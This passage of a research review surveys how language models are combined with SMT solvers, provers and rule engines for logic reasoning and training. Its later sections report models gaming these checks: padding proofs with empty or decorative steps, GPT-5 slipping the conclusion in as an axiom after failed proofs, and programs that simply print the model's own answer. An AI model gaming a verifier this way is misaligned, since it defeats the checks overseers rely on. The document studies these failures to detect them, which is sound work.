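| MAD-Logic without debate over translations | 99.4% | 89.2% | 90.0% |
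| MAD-Logic without solver agents in the reasoning debate | 95.6% | 79.3% | 84.7% |
| MAD-Logic without ordinary-language agents in the reasoning debate | 99.2% | 90.7% | 94.0% |

Removing the solver agents from the full system caused the largest loss, 12.7 points on ProofWriter. Debate over translations contributed up to 4.3 points, and the ordinary-language agents contributed little. But CortexDebate was at most 2 points behind the full system on these tests, and at most 2.2 points behind on the three others, which include law school admission puzzles. A good debate in ordinary language may therefore do almost as well as one with solvers.

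The summary of the ablation also lists no version in which the same agents vote without debating, so the effect of the second debate remains unknown. *Debate or Vote* suggests that voting may account for much of that effect.

The final answer has no formal guarantee. A solver's derivation is valid for the formal translation of the problem, but a language model then turns the derivation into prose and may change the conclusion after reading the other arguments. The solver does not check the new version. In the vote, a solver-backed argument counts the same as any other.

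### A solver that breaks ties

Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) give Z3's result more weight in FregeLogic, a system they built for a competition on syllogisms and describe in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*. A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises about categories, such as "all penguins are birds". The task is to judge whether the argument is valid, whether or not its conclusion is believable. Models, like people, tend to accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions and reject valid ones with absurd conclusions.

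Five classifiers vote on each syllogism. Each pairs one of three open models (Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-32B) with one of four prompts, and none receives the others' answers. If the vote is 5–0 or 4–1, the majority decides. If it is 3–2, a language model extracts the three categories and the form of each statement, and Z3 tests whether the premises are consistent. Z3 then runs the refutation test, unless the premises contradict each other, in which case the majority decides.

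| Who decides | Accuracy on 960 syllogisms |
|---|---|
| The majority, always | 93.4% |
| Z3 on 3–2 votes, the majority otherwise | 94.3% |
| Z3 on 3–2 and 4–1 votes, the majority otherwise | 91.7% |
| Z3, always | 74.7% |

The vote was 3–2 on 76 syllogisms, and Z3 overruled the majority on 30 of them. It was right 19 times and wrong 11 times, a net gain of eight correct answers. Chance could easily produce that split, so this is weak evidence that the tiebreaker helps. The evidence for limiting Z3 to close votes is much stronger, since accuracy fell when Z3 had more influence on the final answer.

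Z3 did badly on its own because of translation errors. It was right on 97.6% of the invalid syllogisms but only 52.2% of the valid ones. An extraction error usually breaks the link between premises and conclusion, which makes a valid argument look invalid but seldom makes an invalid one look valid. All 11 wrong decisions fit this pattern. In one, the premises were that some fish are penguins and that all penguins "belong to the class of birds". The extraction treated "class of birds" and "birds" as different categories, so Z3 could not conclude that some birds are fish.

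Akinfaderin and Diallo attribute all 11 errors to extraction, but one of their examples has another problem. It argues that some trees are not roses because every rose is a flower and no flower is a tree. This follows only if at least one tree exists. The published encoding includes the assumption that the subject of each "all" or "no" premise exists, which covers roses and flowers but not trees. Z3 would therefore reject the argument even after a perfect extraction. As with "or", the verdict depends on an interpretation that someone must choose beforehand. The researchers chose theirs after finding seven syllogisms in the dataset whose "valid" label is correct only if the categories have members.

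Using disagreement among the classifiers to decide when to call the solver takes little compute, but it misses errors that the classifiers share. The researchers found that all five were wrong on some syllogisms, apparently because of how believable the conclusion was, so these syllogisms never reached Z3.

### Solver output as context

*MAC-Reasoner* (Lin, Zheng and Chen, 2026) gives one language model four roles, which cooperate in sequence and do not debate. As translator, the model writes the problem as a Z3 program, and as refiner, it repairs the program if it fails to run. Z3 then tests the answer options. As summarizer, the model describes the results in ordinary language, including a satisfying assignment for each `sat` verdict and the conflicting constraints for each `unsat` verdict. As reasoner, it reads the original problem and this summary, then answers, so Z3's results inform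 the final answer but do not determine it.

Comparing this arrangement with Logic-LM, which uses the solver's result as its answer, shows what the arrangement adds. Both systems fall back on chain of thought if the formal part fails.

| Model | Law school puzzles, chain of thought | Law school puzzles, Logic-LM | Law school puzzles, MAC-Reasoner | Four tests, chain of thought | Four tests, MAC-Reasoner |
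|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.3% | 85.7% | 91.7% | 63.3% | 83.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 84.3% | 83.0% | 86.9% | 80.2% | 84.9% |
| Doubao-1.5-pro | 50.4% | 63.0% | 71.3% | 43.4% | 69.0% |

With the two stronger models, Logic-LM did worse than chain of thought on the law school puzzles, while MAC-Reasoner did better. All figures come from single runs, and there are only 230 law school puzzles, so gaps of 2 or 3 points are uncertain. Gemini and Doubao each gained more than 30 points on two tests from Big-Bench Extra Hard, too much to be chance. On grid puzzles, for example, Gemini's accuracy rose from 42.0% to 77.5%. DeepSeek already did well on both tests with chain of thought, and gained only 6.5 points on the grid puzzles and 0.5 points on the other test.

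One example shows why a model may do better when it can question the solver's result. A puzzle asked what must be true about how three companies share a group of buildings. Because of a translation error, Z3 derived that one company must own a class 1 building. The reasoner worked out an allocation that satisfied every condition without giving that company such a building, so it rejected the result and chose the correct option. A model that can question the solver can also reject a correct result, and the study does not report how often that happens.

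Lin and colleagues also tested whether the model was just copying Z3's verdicts. They deleted the words that marked each result as satisfiable or unsatisfiable and shuffled the results so their order no longer matched the answer options. Doubao's accuracy stayed about the same on the law school puzzles (72.2%, against 71.3% with the verdicts) and fell by only 1.5 points on the grid puzzles. On a test with 27 answer options, it fell from 44.0% to 27.5%, still well above the 12.0% for chain of thought.

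This suggests that the details of the solver's output help, but it does not isolate the solver's contribution. A model could still infer the verdicts from any satisfying assignments and conflicts in the remaining text. The study also does not test a version in which the model writes a similar analysis of each option without running Z3, which would show how much of the gain comes from the solver and how much from examining every option before answering.

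### An outside checker for disputed steps

*CoEvo* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026) uses debate to find the steps that need checking and a program outside the model, called an oracle, to settle whether they are correct. In all three domains tested, the oracle is a rule engine rather than an SMT solver. It compares a step with a list of written rules. The lists contain 90 rules for faults in air-conditioning equipment, 186 for medical diagnosis and 58 for law, and each took 28 to 62 hours of expert work to build.

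The oracle's verdicts also mean something different from a solver's. The oracle passes a step if it is consistent with the rules under the step's stated premises. Such a step may still be "consistent but not entailed", as defined earlier, so a pass does not prove that the step follows from its premises. The oracle abstains if its rules do not cover the step. The model writes its steps in a fixed format that the oracle can read, which avoids most of the translation problem but limits the method to subjects that someone has already written rules for.

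CoEvo uses debate only during training. A single model, Qwen3-8B, writes several chains for the same case, and the oracle screens each step. A program then looks for pairs of steps that cannot both be true. For example, one chain might attribute cold air to a stuck valve and another to a different fault. In a single round of debate, the challenger must name a rule and a question about the case that would distinguish the two explanations. The oracle answers the question using a full description of the case, which is hidden from the model. The model gains reward for the step that the oracle upholds and loses reward for the one it overturns. If the oracle cannot settle the dispute, neither step changes the reward.

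Zhang, Wang and Liu avoid voting among the chains because the chains all come from the same model and share its weaknesses. Their experiments on air-conditioning faults support this choice. In these experiments, a chain counts as correct only if its conclusion is right, all its checkable steps pass, and those steps are enough to establish the conclusion.

| Training method | Correct chains |
|---|---|
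| CoEvo | 92.7% |
| Oracle consults the full case for every step, at 3.4 times the cost | 92.4% |
| A trained process reward model replaces the oracle | 88.3% |
| Fixed rules choose the questions instead of debate | 87.9% |
| No reward for the outcome of debates | 86.4% |
| The model's own votes replace the oracle | 78.8% |

Replacing the oracle with votes lowered performance by 13.9 points, far more than any change to the debate did. Debate was still useful, because its questions worked better than those from fixed rules. But consulting the full case for every step did just as well without using disputes to choose steps, so the main benefit of debate here is that it reduces the work of checking.

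The trained model produced correct chains 82.1% of the time on average across the three domains, compared with 71.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The comparison favors CoEvo because Claude had no training on these tasks and the scoring rules come from the same body of knowledge as the training oracle. The rules still seem valid, since human experts agreed with about nine in ten of the scorer's verdicts.

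The study also measured how well disagreement between chains identifies errors. By the oracle's rules, between 42.5% and 46.1% of the disputed steps were wrong, depending on the domain, compared with 7.2% to 10.6% of similar steps on which the chains agreed. A checker that can't check every step should therefore start with the disputed ones. Errors in the undisputed steps are never debated, and Zhang and colleagues note that the other checks catch only some of them.

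## Experiments that train models on solver verdicts

CoEvo rewards a model during training for steps that a rule engine accepts. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 instead base rewards on an SMT solver or theorem prover, which can test for entailment as well as consistency. Most of these systems use the checker only during training. In earlier attempts, fine-tuning on chains that had passed VeriCoT raised accuracy by a few points at most, and fine-tuning on LogicTrack's records did not make steps pass more often.

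### Why answer rewards reinforce bad steps

In reinforcement learning, a model writes many responses, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Most of the studies below build on GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares several responses to the same question. If a response earns reward r, and the rewards in its group have mean m and standard deviation s, its advantage is:

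advantage = (r − m) / s

A positive advantage makes every word of the response more likely, and a negative one makes every word less likely.

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and four of eight responses are right. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. Every step gets the advantage of its response. An invalid step in a right response therefore gets +1, as does a valid but irrelevant step, while a valid step in a wrong response gets −1.

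In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on ProverQA, a set of computer-generated logic problems, rewarding it for correct answers. On the hard problems, accuracy rose from 46.0% to 91.3%, but the share of responses with both a correct answer and valid reasoning, as judged by GPT-OSS-120B, rose only from 9.0% to 22.0%. In one typical error, the model treated "not self-centered" as if it meant "selfless".

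### Rewarding whole chains

The same researchers designed an alternative called PRoSFI. The model writes its reasoning in prose, then lists the steps in a fixed format. Each entry has a label, the premises and earlier steps that it relies on, a conclusion written as a formula, and the name of a logical rule. After the model has finished, a formal prover checks every step, and the response as a whole earns one of four rewards:

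- 1.0 if the answer is right and every step passes
- 0.3 if the answer is right but some step fails
- 0.1 if the answer is wrong but the format is correct
- 0 otherwise

The table compares PRoSFI to answer rewards and to a version in which the model had to write full Lean proofs. "Sound" means that the judge found both the answer and the reasoning correct. The extra set contains 128 problems that are harder than any in the training data.

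| Training | Right, hard set | Sound, hard set | Right, extra set | Sound, extra set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer rewards | 91.3% | 22.0% | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Full Lean proofs | 92.3% | 33.1% | 83.2% | 10.5% |
| PRoSFI | 93.0% | 76.1% | 91.9% | 56.1% |

PRoSFI had little effect on accuracy on the hard set but more than tripled the share of sound responses. The results were similar on puzzles about knights and knaves. After PRoSFI training on puzzles with three to seven characters, the model gave sound responses to 80.9% of puzzles with eight, compared with 47.9% after training with answer rewards.

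The researchers used a judge because the prover checks only the listed steps, and the prose may contain errors that aren't in the list. They checked 20 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found it accurate, though slightly too strict with PRoSFI. This small sample gives no sign that the judge favored PRoSFI.

A single reward for the whole chain still doesn't reflect how many steps are invalid. If the answer is right, a chain with one invalid step out of ten earns 0.3, the same as a chain with ten invalid steps.

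### How PROOF-R1 assigns credit

Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, describe PROOF-R1, which scores each step separately. The model lists its steps in the same format as in PRoSFI, and a checker goes through them in order, applying four tests:

1. **Format.** The entry must contain the required fields, including a unique label.
2. **Entailment.** Z3 must return `unsat` for the cited premises and steps together with the negated conclusion.
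3. **Rule.** The inference must fit the rule that the model named, such as "from A → B and A, derive B".
4. **Progress.** The conclusion must not repeat an earlier one, restate something the step cites, or be true in every case.

A step earns 0 if it fails the format test and 0.1 if it has the right format but does not follow. It earns 0.3 if it follows but fails the rule or progress test, and 1.0 if it passes every test.

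Later steps can rely only on conclusions that have passed the first two tests. A step that cites a rejected conclusion also fails. For the rule test, the checker keeps a separate list of conclusions that have also passed that test.

The checker then works backwards from the final answer through the steps that each conclusion cites. Only the steps it reaches share in the credit for a right answer. The total credit for a step is:

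credit = 3 × (step reward − average reward for that rule) + answer advantage

The last term is 0 for steps that the answer does not depend on. The running average covers recent steps that used the same rule, because some rules are harder to apply than others. It starts at 0.5 and stays between 0.3 and 0.7.

To see how this works, take a problem with five premises:

1. Dana is a nurse.
2. Every nurse has a badge.
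3. Everyone with a badge has a locker.
4. Everyone with a badge and training can enter the ward.
5. Every nurse has training.

The question is whether Dana can enter the ward. The model writes four steps, then correctly selects "yes". Suppose that half of the eight responses are right, so the answer advantage is +1, and that every rule's average is still 0.5.

| Step | Cites | Step reward | Does the answer depend on it? | Credit |
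|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Dana has a badge | Premises 1 and 2 | 1.0 | Yes | 3 × 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 |
| B. Dana has a locker | Step A, premise 3 | 1.0 | No | 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 |
| C. Dana has training | Step A, premise 4 | 0.1 | Yes | 3 × (−0.4) + 1 = −0.2 |
| D. Dana can enter the ward | Steps A and C, premise 4 | 0.1 | Yes | 3 × (−0.4) + 1 = −0.2 |

Step C is true because it follows from premises 1 and 5. But the model cited premise 4, which covers what people with training may do, not who has training. Step D would follow if step C were available, but the checker rejected step C. If the model had cited premises 1 and 5 in step C, both steps would have passed and earned 2.5. Answer rewards alone would have given all four steps +1, and PRoSFI would have given the whole response 0.3.

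The published formula can reward an invalid step, because the step shares in the answer credit if the answer depends on it. If only one of the eight responses were right, its answer advantage would be about 2.6, and the invalid step C would earn +1.4. A valid version would earn +4.1, so training would still favor it, but would reinforce the invalid step too. The paper mentions further adjustments to the credit that may reduce this problem, but doesn't give their formulas.

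### Results for PROOF-R1

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on the hard part of ProverQA. LogicAgent and Graph of Verification (GoV) do not train the model but call it several times for each problem. The last two columns give shares of individual steps, not of complete proofs.

| Method | Right answers | Steps that pass the entailment test | Steps that pass the rule test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicAgent | 40.0% | 38.1% | 15.7% |
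| GoV | 26.8% | 54.5% | 10.3% |
| Fine-tuning on example proofs | 30.8% | 57.6% | 9.5% |
| Answer rewards | 23.5% | 48.9% | 6.0% |
| PRoSFI | 38.6% | 47.8% | 8.3% |
| PROOF-R1 | 44.9% | 58.7% | 19.4% |

PROOF-R1 did best on all three measures, but PRoSFI's accuracy of 38.6% is far below the 93.0% reported in its own paper, which used the same base model and the hard part of the same dataset. In that paper, Chen and colleagues left out problems whose answer is "uncertain" and trained on batches of 64 problems. Zhang and colleagues kept those problems, used batches of 8, and had to write their own version of PRoSFI because its code was not public. PROOF-R1's lead comes from one fairly light training schedule, and a longer or larger one might change the ranking.

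A stronger model, Qwen3-8B, already answered more than 95% of all the ProverQA problems correctly with several of the methods. LogicAgent and GoV were slightly more accurate than PROOF-R1, but they used about 12,600 and 9,100 tokens (words or parts of words) per response, compared with 1,200 for PROOF-R1. PROOF-R1 had the highest share of steps that passed the rule test, at 94.4%, compared with 89.3% for PRoSFI.

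With the full method, Qwen3-8B's steps on the hard problems passed the rule test 90.2% of the time. The rate fell to 85.7% when all steps shared the answer credit, and to 57.7% without the rewards for verified steps. Accuracy changed less, falling from 92.6% to 89.6% and 90.3%, respectively.

The improvement carried over to problems from other sources. Training Qwen3-8B on ProverQA raised its accuracy on ProofWriter from 80.9% to 94.9% and the share of its steps that passed the entailment test from 77.1% to 97.6%. On 51 FOLIO problems, accuracy rose by only 2 points, but the share of steps that passed the test rose from 64.5% to 82.6%.

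In all these tests, the premises and answer options came with formulas attached, so the model only had to write its conclusions as formulas. PROOF-R1 therefore avoids most of the translation, which caused many of the failures in VeriCoT and LINC. Its results show what solver rewards can achieve when a problem has a reliable formal version. ProverQA problems have one because a program generates them from logical formulas, but contracts and medical articles do not.

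### Checking the verdicts themselves

Wrong verdicts from Z3 would produce wrong rewards in training, so Zhang and colleagues audited its verdicts. They took responses from three versions of Qwen2.5-7B: the original model, one fine-tuned on example proofs, and one trained with PROOF-R1. Z3 checked whether each step followed from what it cited, this time treating earlier conclusions as available even if they had failed. It accepted 18,734 steps and rejected 12,200. The program could not process another 654, mostly because it could not parse their formulas.

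The researchers then repeated the checks with two other SMT solvers, cvc5 and veriT, and with the proof assistant Isabelle, which searched for proofs and counterexamples without using an SMT solver. All three confirmed every one of the 18,734 steps that Z3 had accepted. cvc5 also confirmed every rejection, and Isabelle confirmed all but two, which it left undecided. veriT left 1,240 rejections undecided, all of them involving quantifiers, and confirmed the rest.

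GPT-5.5 reviewed a sample of 2,000 steps without being shown the solvers' verdicts or which model had written each step. It classified all 1,185 steps that the solvers had accepted as valid. Of the 772 steps they had rejected, it classified 767 as invalid, two as valid, and three as uncertain.

The solver bugs that *Once4All* found therefore seem not to have affected formulas this simple. But all the tools were given the same formulas, so the audit could not detect a formula that misstates the English sentence.

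### Other ways to train on verdicts

*LogicReward* (Xu, Fei and colleagues, 2025) also uses a theorem prover to reward logically correct steps, but it builds its training data in advance. According to Zhang and colleagues, it collects reasoning from the model being trained and from GPT-4o and arranges it into preference pairs of a better and a worse attempt. Finishing all the proving before training is simpler than running a prover throughout, but the data cannot cover new mistakes the model starts making as it trains.

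LogicReward starts from ordinary language, so it has to translate each step. It makes ambiguous wording more explicit before the Isabelle prover checks it. *LogicReward* reports that the resulting 8-billion-parameter model beat GPT-4o by 11.6% and o4-mini by 2% on tests of logic and language inference, though newer models have since replaced both GPT-4o and o4-mini.

*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to argue three cases for every question: that the statement is true, that it is false, and that the premises do not settle it. Lean checks the proofs in the first two cases. Each case has its own reward in addition to the reward for the final answer, so a response can earn credit for a sound proof even if another part is wrong. The third case has no proof to check, so its reward depends on the answer key and on consistency with the rest of the response. Averaged over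 six test sets, VeriLogic beat the strongest alternative by 1.8% with Qwen3-8B and by 6.4% with the smaller Qwen3-4B.

In *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues use Z3 and Isabelle to label errors in formal reasoning tasks, then train a process reward model on those labels. This avoids most of the cost of human labelling, but the trained model's scores are not formally guaranteed to be correct.

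### Training a model to use Z3

The systems above check what a model has already written, whereas Sequent-Prover, by Ganguly and colleagues, is a family of models trained to use Z3 while they work on a problem. A model writes an SMT-LIB program, reads the solver's verdict or error message, and then repairs the program, writes another, or answers. It can make up to ten attempts.

The training data came from another model, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, which tried each problem at least three times without seeing the answer. Most of the problems were law school admission puzzles, grid puzzles and FOLIO questions. A program then sorted the records of these attempts into three groups:

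- **Gold (10,785 records):** The answer was right, and at least one program ran, returned a verdict and had real content drawn from the problem.
- **Silver (464):** The answer was right, but the programs gave it little support.
- **Rejected (2,995):** The answer was wrong, the model never finished, or it used the solver improperly or not at all.

In many rejected attempts at the law school puzzles, the model kept calling Z3 and never gave an answer. On FOLIO, it often translated the premises inconsistently or confused "false" with "uncertain".

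The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen models of three sizes on the gold records. They then used preference training to make the models favor gold records over silver or rejected ones for the same problem. They evaluated the models on 7,254 problems from 37 test sets, with four attempts per problem.

| Model | Stage | Right per attempt | All four attempts right | Solver calls with errors | Solver calls returning `unsat` |
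|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Original | 85.6% | 64.1% | 41.3% | 12.3% |
| 4B | Fine-tuned | 96.0% | 89.2% | 19.1% | 35.0% |
| 4B | With preference training | 97.0% | 91.7% | 19.0% | 35.3% |
| 9B | Original | 94.8% | 85.8% | 26.0% | 22.7% |
| 9B | Fine-tuned | 97.2% | 92.3% | 13.9% | 38.7% |
| 9B | With preference training | 97.7% | 93.4% | 14.4% | 40.0% |
| 27B | Original | 99.1% | 97.7% | 16.9% | 25.0% |
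| 27B | Fine-tuned | 98.9% | 97.1% | 5.8% | 44.5% |
| 27B | With preference training | 99.5% | 98.6% | 5.5% | 49.1% |

The smallest model gained the most, mainly in consistency. The original 4B model got at least one of its four attempts right on 97.0% of the problems, so it could already solve most of them, but not reliably. On ProofWriter, the share of problems the model got right every time rose from 7.4% to 92.6% after training.

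The largest model had little room to improve, and fine-tuning made it slightly worse. The filter removes failed attempts, so the model trains only on the teacher model's successful ones. That helps a small model that often writes broken programs, but a larger one may already be more reliable than its teacher. The original 27B model got all four attempts right on 78.5% of the law school puzzles, while the teacher got all three right on 48.4% of the similar puzzles in the training set. Preference training, which also uses the failed attempts, raised the 27B model's figure to 92.0%.

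The larger model did learn to write cleaner programs. Its error rate fell by two-thirds, and it obtained `unsat` verdicts about twice as often. The increase in `unsat` verdicts matters for questions about what follows from the premises, because only an `unsat` verdict can prove entailment.

The absolute accuracy scores are less trustworthy than comparisons between stages of the same model. In a separate comparison of training methods, the final 4B model scored 60.3% on five test sets. In the main evaluation, it averaged 89.5% on three of those five, and its other results imply at least 88% on a fourth. The paper does not explain the difference. The original 27B model also got every attempt right on 800 free-form questions, which would be surprising under strict grading.

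### Whether models learn to satisfy the checker

A model can satisfy an entailment test without making progress. "Dana is a nurse or she is not" follows from any premises, and so does a repeat of an earlier step. Ali, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Novel Deductions*, designed a system called SPRING to reward only steps that add something. Z3 classifies each step:

- **Valid:** The step follows from the premises and the basic rules of the puzzle.
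- **Tautological:** The step follows from the basic rules alone, such as "each house has one owner".
- **Novel:** The step is valid, but it is not tautological, does not restate a premise, and does not already follow from the earlier steps and the basic rules.
- **Contradictory:** The step conflicts with the premises or with earlier steps.

In the example about Dana, "Dana has a badge" is novel when it first appears. If "Dana has a badge or a bicycle" comes later, it is valid but not novel, because step A already entails it. "Dana has a locker" is novel even though the answer does not need it, so a novel step can be irrelevant.

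SPRING rewards novel steps and penalizes contradictory ones. Compared with the best training with answer rewards, it raised accuracy by up to 15.4 points on grid puzzles and up to 11.4 points on law school puzzles. Successful reasoning chains became shorter, which suggests that the models did not collect rewards by adding filler.

PROOF-R1's progress test has a similar purpose. An empty step earns at most 0.3, and the formula subtracts an average that is never below 0.3, so the step reward never gives an empty step positive credit. A model could still pad its proof with valid but irrelevant steps like step B, which earned 1.5, but there is no sign that this happened. Qwen2.5-7B wrote about 355 tokens per response after PROOF-R1 training, almost exactly as many as before. It wrote 646 after PRoSFI training and 836 after training with answer rewards.

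There is better evidence that this model learned to fit the checker's format. Across all the ProverQA problems, PROOF-R1 raised the share of steps that passed the rule test from 18.9% to 41.2%, but the share that passed the entailment test rose only from 67.6% to 70.2%. Much of what the model learned was therefore how to name its inferences correctly and break them into the expected pieces. Another model, GLM-Z1-9B, improved more on the entailment test, which 82.6% of its steps passed before training and 95.0% passed after.

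Better reasoning steps do not always lead to more accurate answers. PRoSFI greatly improved the reasoning on hard ProverQA problems but raised accuracy by less than 2 points over answer rewards. *Logic-Verified GRPO* compares GRPO with and without a Z3 reward for each step on a 3-billion-parameter model. Both versions raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points, and the Z3 reward mainly brought the model's confidence closer to its accuracy. SPRING's larger gains came on puzzles, where each deduction narrows the remaining possibilities.

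When a model writes whole SMT-LIB programs, the equivalent of an empty step is a program that runs but doesn't represent the problem. Ganguly and colleagues describe two kinds. A trivial program has almost no content, such as a single assertion that true is true. A decorative program has real content, but little of it relates to the problem. To detect decorative programs, their filter requires at least a quarter of the important words in the question to appear in the program.

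This test is easy to pass because it also counts words in comments, which Z3 ignores. But even with comments deleted, the trained models' programs used more of the question's words than the original models' programs did, so copying names into comments does not explain the whole gain.

The filter against empty programs had little effect on accuracy. The fine-tuned 4B model scored 58.5% on five hard test sets with the filter and 58.3% without it. Training on answers alone, without the records of solver use, lowered the score to 40.7%. The model seems to have learned mainly from complete, successful attempts, most of which probably contained meaningful programs anyway.

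A program can also pass these tests and still be wrong. In one FOLIO question, the animals near a campus are rabbits and squirrels, and the task is to decide whether Rockie is a turtle. The right answer is "uncertain", because no premise states that a rabbit cannot be a turtle. The original 4B model added that rule, obtained `unsat` and answered "false". Its program ran, used words from the question and led to a real verdict, so only the answer key could reveal the error. If the correct answer had been "false", the filter would not have detected the invented premise.

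## Studies of errors in translating language into logic

A solver tests only the formulas it is given, so a translation error, such as the invented rule about Rockie, can lead to a wrong verdict even when the solver works correctly. A wrong verdict is either a false pass, which accepts a step that does not follow from its premises, or a false alarm, which rejects a step that does.

A translation error can cause a false alarm or let through a step that doesn't follow, depending on whether it makes a formula stronger or weaker than the sentence. One formula is stronger than another if it entails the other but not the reverse. Premises that are too strong never cause a false alarm, because they still entail everything the real premises entail, but they may also entail steps that don't follow. Premises that are too weak cause only false alarms. The effects are reversed for the step itself, because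 a version that is too weak is easier to prove.

### How formulas go wrong

Translators often drop a premise:

```
Every nurse has a badge, and Dana is a nurse. So Dana has a badge.
∀x (Nurse(x) → Badge(x)), therefore Badge(Dana)
```

The formula leaves out "Dana is a nurse", so the solver rejects a valid step. Dropping a condition from within a premise instead makes the solver accept invalid steps. If "trained nurses can enter the ward" becomes ∀x (Nurse(x) → Enter(x)), the rule also covers untrained nurses, and the solver will accept a step concluding that an untrained nurse can enter.

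Phrases such as "only if" can lead to a reversed implication:

```
Staff can enter the ward only if they have a badge.
∀x (Badge(x) → Enter(x))
```

The correct formula has Enter(x) → Badge(x), while the mistranslation has Badge(x) → Enter(x). Neither implies the other, so both kinds of error are possible. Under the mistranslation, "Dana has a badge, so Dana can enter" is a false pass, and "Dana can enter, so Dana has a badge" is a false alarm.

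The order of the quantifiers also matters:

```
Every nurse reports to a doctor.
∃y (Doctor(y) ∧ ∀x (Nurse(x) → ReportsTo(x, y)))
```

This formula means that all the nurses report to the same doctor. It is too strong, so the solver would wrongly accept the step "Dana and Eli are nurses, so they report to the same doctor". The same mistake in a conclusion would make the solver reject a correct step.

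One concept may end up with two names:

```
Nurses are clinical staff, and clinicians park free. So nurses park free.
∀x (Nurse(x) → ClinicalStaff(x)), ∀x (Clinician(x) → ParksFree(x)), therefore ∀x (Nurse(x) → ParksFree(x))
```

When a translation gives one concept two names, the solver cannot connect them, so it rejects a valid step. Giving two concepts the same name causes the solver to accept invalid steps instead. If one predicate covers both light weight and light color, the solver will accept the inference from "feathers are light" and "nothing light is dark" to "feathers are never dark."

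Finally, the translator may write the answer in as an assumption:

```
Dana is a nurse. So Dana can enter the ward.
Nurse(Dana), Enter(Dana), therefore Enter(Dana)
```

This is a false pass, and it would be one for any conclusion that does not follow from the premises.

A formula can also be right for its own sentence but unsuitable for later ones. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Every student passed some exam". A translator could treat "passed some exam" as a single property of students or as a relation between students and exams. Both are correct, but only the relation allows a later step to specify which exam a student passed.

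### Whether models exploit the gap

In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether models mistranslate in ways that help a proof succeed. They ran GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 three times on each of 303 logic problems, 203 of them from FOLIO. The models wrote the premises as Lean axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and then tried to prove the conclusion or its negation. Like an SMT solver, Lean cannot check whether an axiom matches the English sentence it translates.

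When the models translated and proved in one pass, the researchers found no sign of systematic gaming. When the models answered "true" or "false", they were right 94–98% of the time. In another test, the models were told to prove each conclusion true in one run and false in another. If the premises are consistent, faithful formulas allow at most one of these proofs. Both proofs succeeded on 7 to 11 of the FOLIO problems, depending on the model and prompt, mostly because the original premises contradicted one another. After the researchers removed eight defective problems, at most four such cases remained. The models usually reported failure when they could not find the proof they had been told to produce.

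Claude Opus 4.5, used as a judge, classified 124 wrong answers from the one-pass runs and attributed 29 to unfaithful formulas. Of these, eleven added world knowledge, four used a wrong quantifier, two reversed an implication, and two included the conclusion as an axiom. Unfaithful formulas accounted for 35% of wrong answers when the prompt included a hint that a literal translation might not be enough, and 16% when it did not.

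The judge probably undercounted translation errors. A valid proof from faithful formulas should give the right answer, so the other 95 cases need another explanation, such as a wrong label, ambiguous wording or an error the judge missed. In a manual check of 50 classifications, the researchers found six missed errors and some correct formulas that the judge had flagged. In one case the judge missed, a question about "a design by Max" became a formula about designs that Max adores.

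Separating translation from proof made the results worse. Here, the model first wrote the formulas, then received them back with an instruction to prove the conclusion without changing them. GPT-5 added an axiom anyway in 107 of 909 runs. Of the 105 additions that the judge classified, 59 were the conclusion itself. The additions tended to follow failed proof attempts, and a program can easily detect them by comparing the original formulas with those used in the proof.

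DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom in only one run, but it made errors in the first stage, where there is no earlier version to compare against. One problem states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asks whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The argument needs a rule linking Tokyo to the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were about the last summer Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Lean accepted the proof, the model gave the expected answer, and the judge did not detect the mistranslation.

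GPT-5 translated the same premise correctly, failed to prove the conclusion, and added that conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain" even though it had a completed proof. A solver's guarantee also doesn't cover the wording of the final answer, because a model writes it and may depart from what the solver established.

### Programs that contain the model's own answer

Reasoning models often work out an answer before they write any formulas. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,000 attempts by three models at scheduling problems, grid puzzles and block-stacking tasks. The prompt told the models to write a program to solve each problem instead of solving it themselves. In 85% of attempts, the model still tried out or eliminated possible values in its reasoning. This took up 24% of all reasoning tokens.

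Most of this work was redundant but harmless, because the program then searched for the answer independently. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran used something from the model's own answer. Some printed it, some fixed part of it in advance, and others arranged the search to find it first.

| Program | Number that ran | Correct output when the model's own answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prints the model's answer | 47 | 0 of 19 |
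| Fixes part of the answer | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Steers the search towards the answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Searches independently | 1,628 | 27 of 84 |

The last column covers only cases where the researchers could check the model's own answer. When that answer was right, every program that just printed it also passed the usual test, which checks only the output. Independent search did not always help, since 37 of the 84 programs in the last row gave the same wrong answer as the model. The model may have misread the problem before answering it or writing the program.

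Forty of the 47 programs that printed an answer came from one model writing Python for one set of problems, so the danger seems smaller with Z3. It is also fairly easy to avoid. Replacing the values in the problem with placeholders, and giving the program the real values only when it ran, left the model little to solve beforehand. This removed 97% of the models' own solving without lowering accuracy, whereas warnings in the prompt removed only about a quarter.

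### When translation helps or hurts accuracy

In *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025) had five models answer questions both directly and by writing SMT-LIB programs for Z3 to solve. Each cell shows accuracy for direct answers, then accuracy with Z3. StrategyQA questions require general knowledge.

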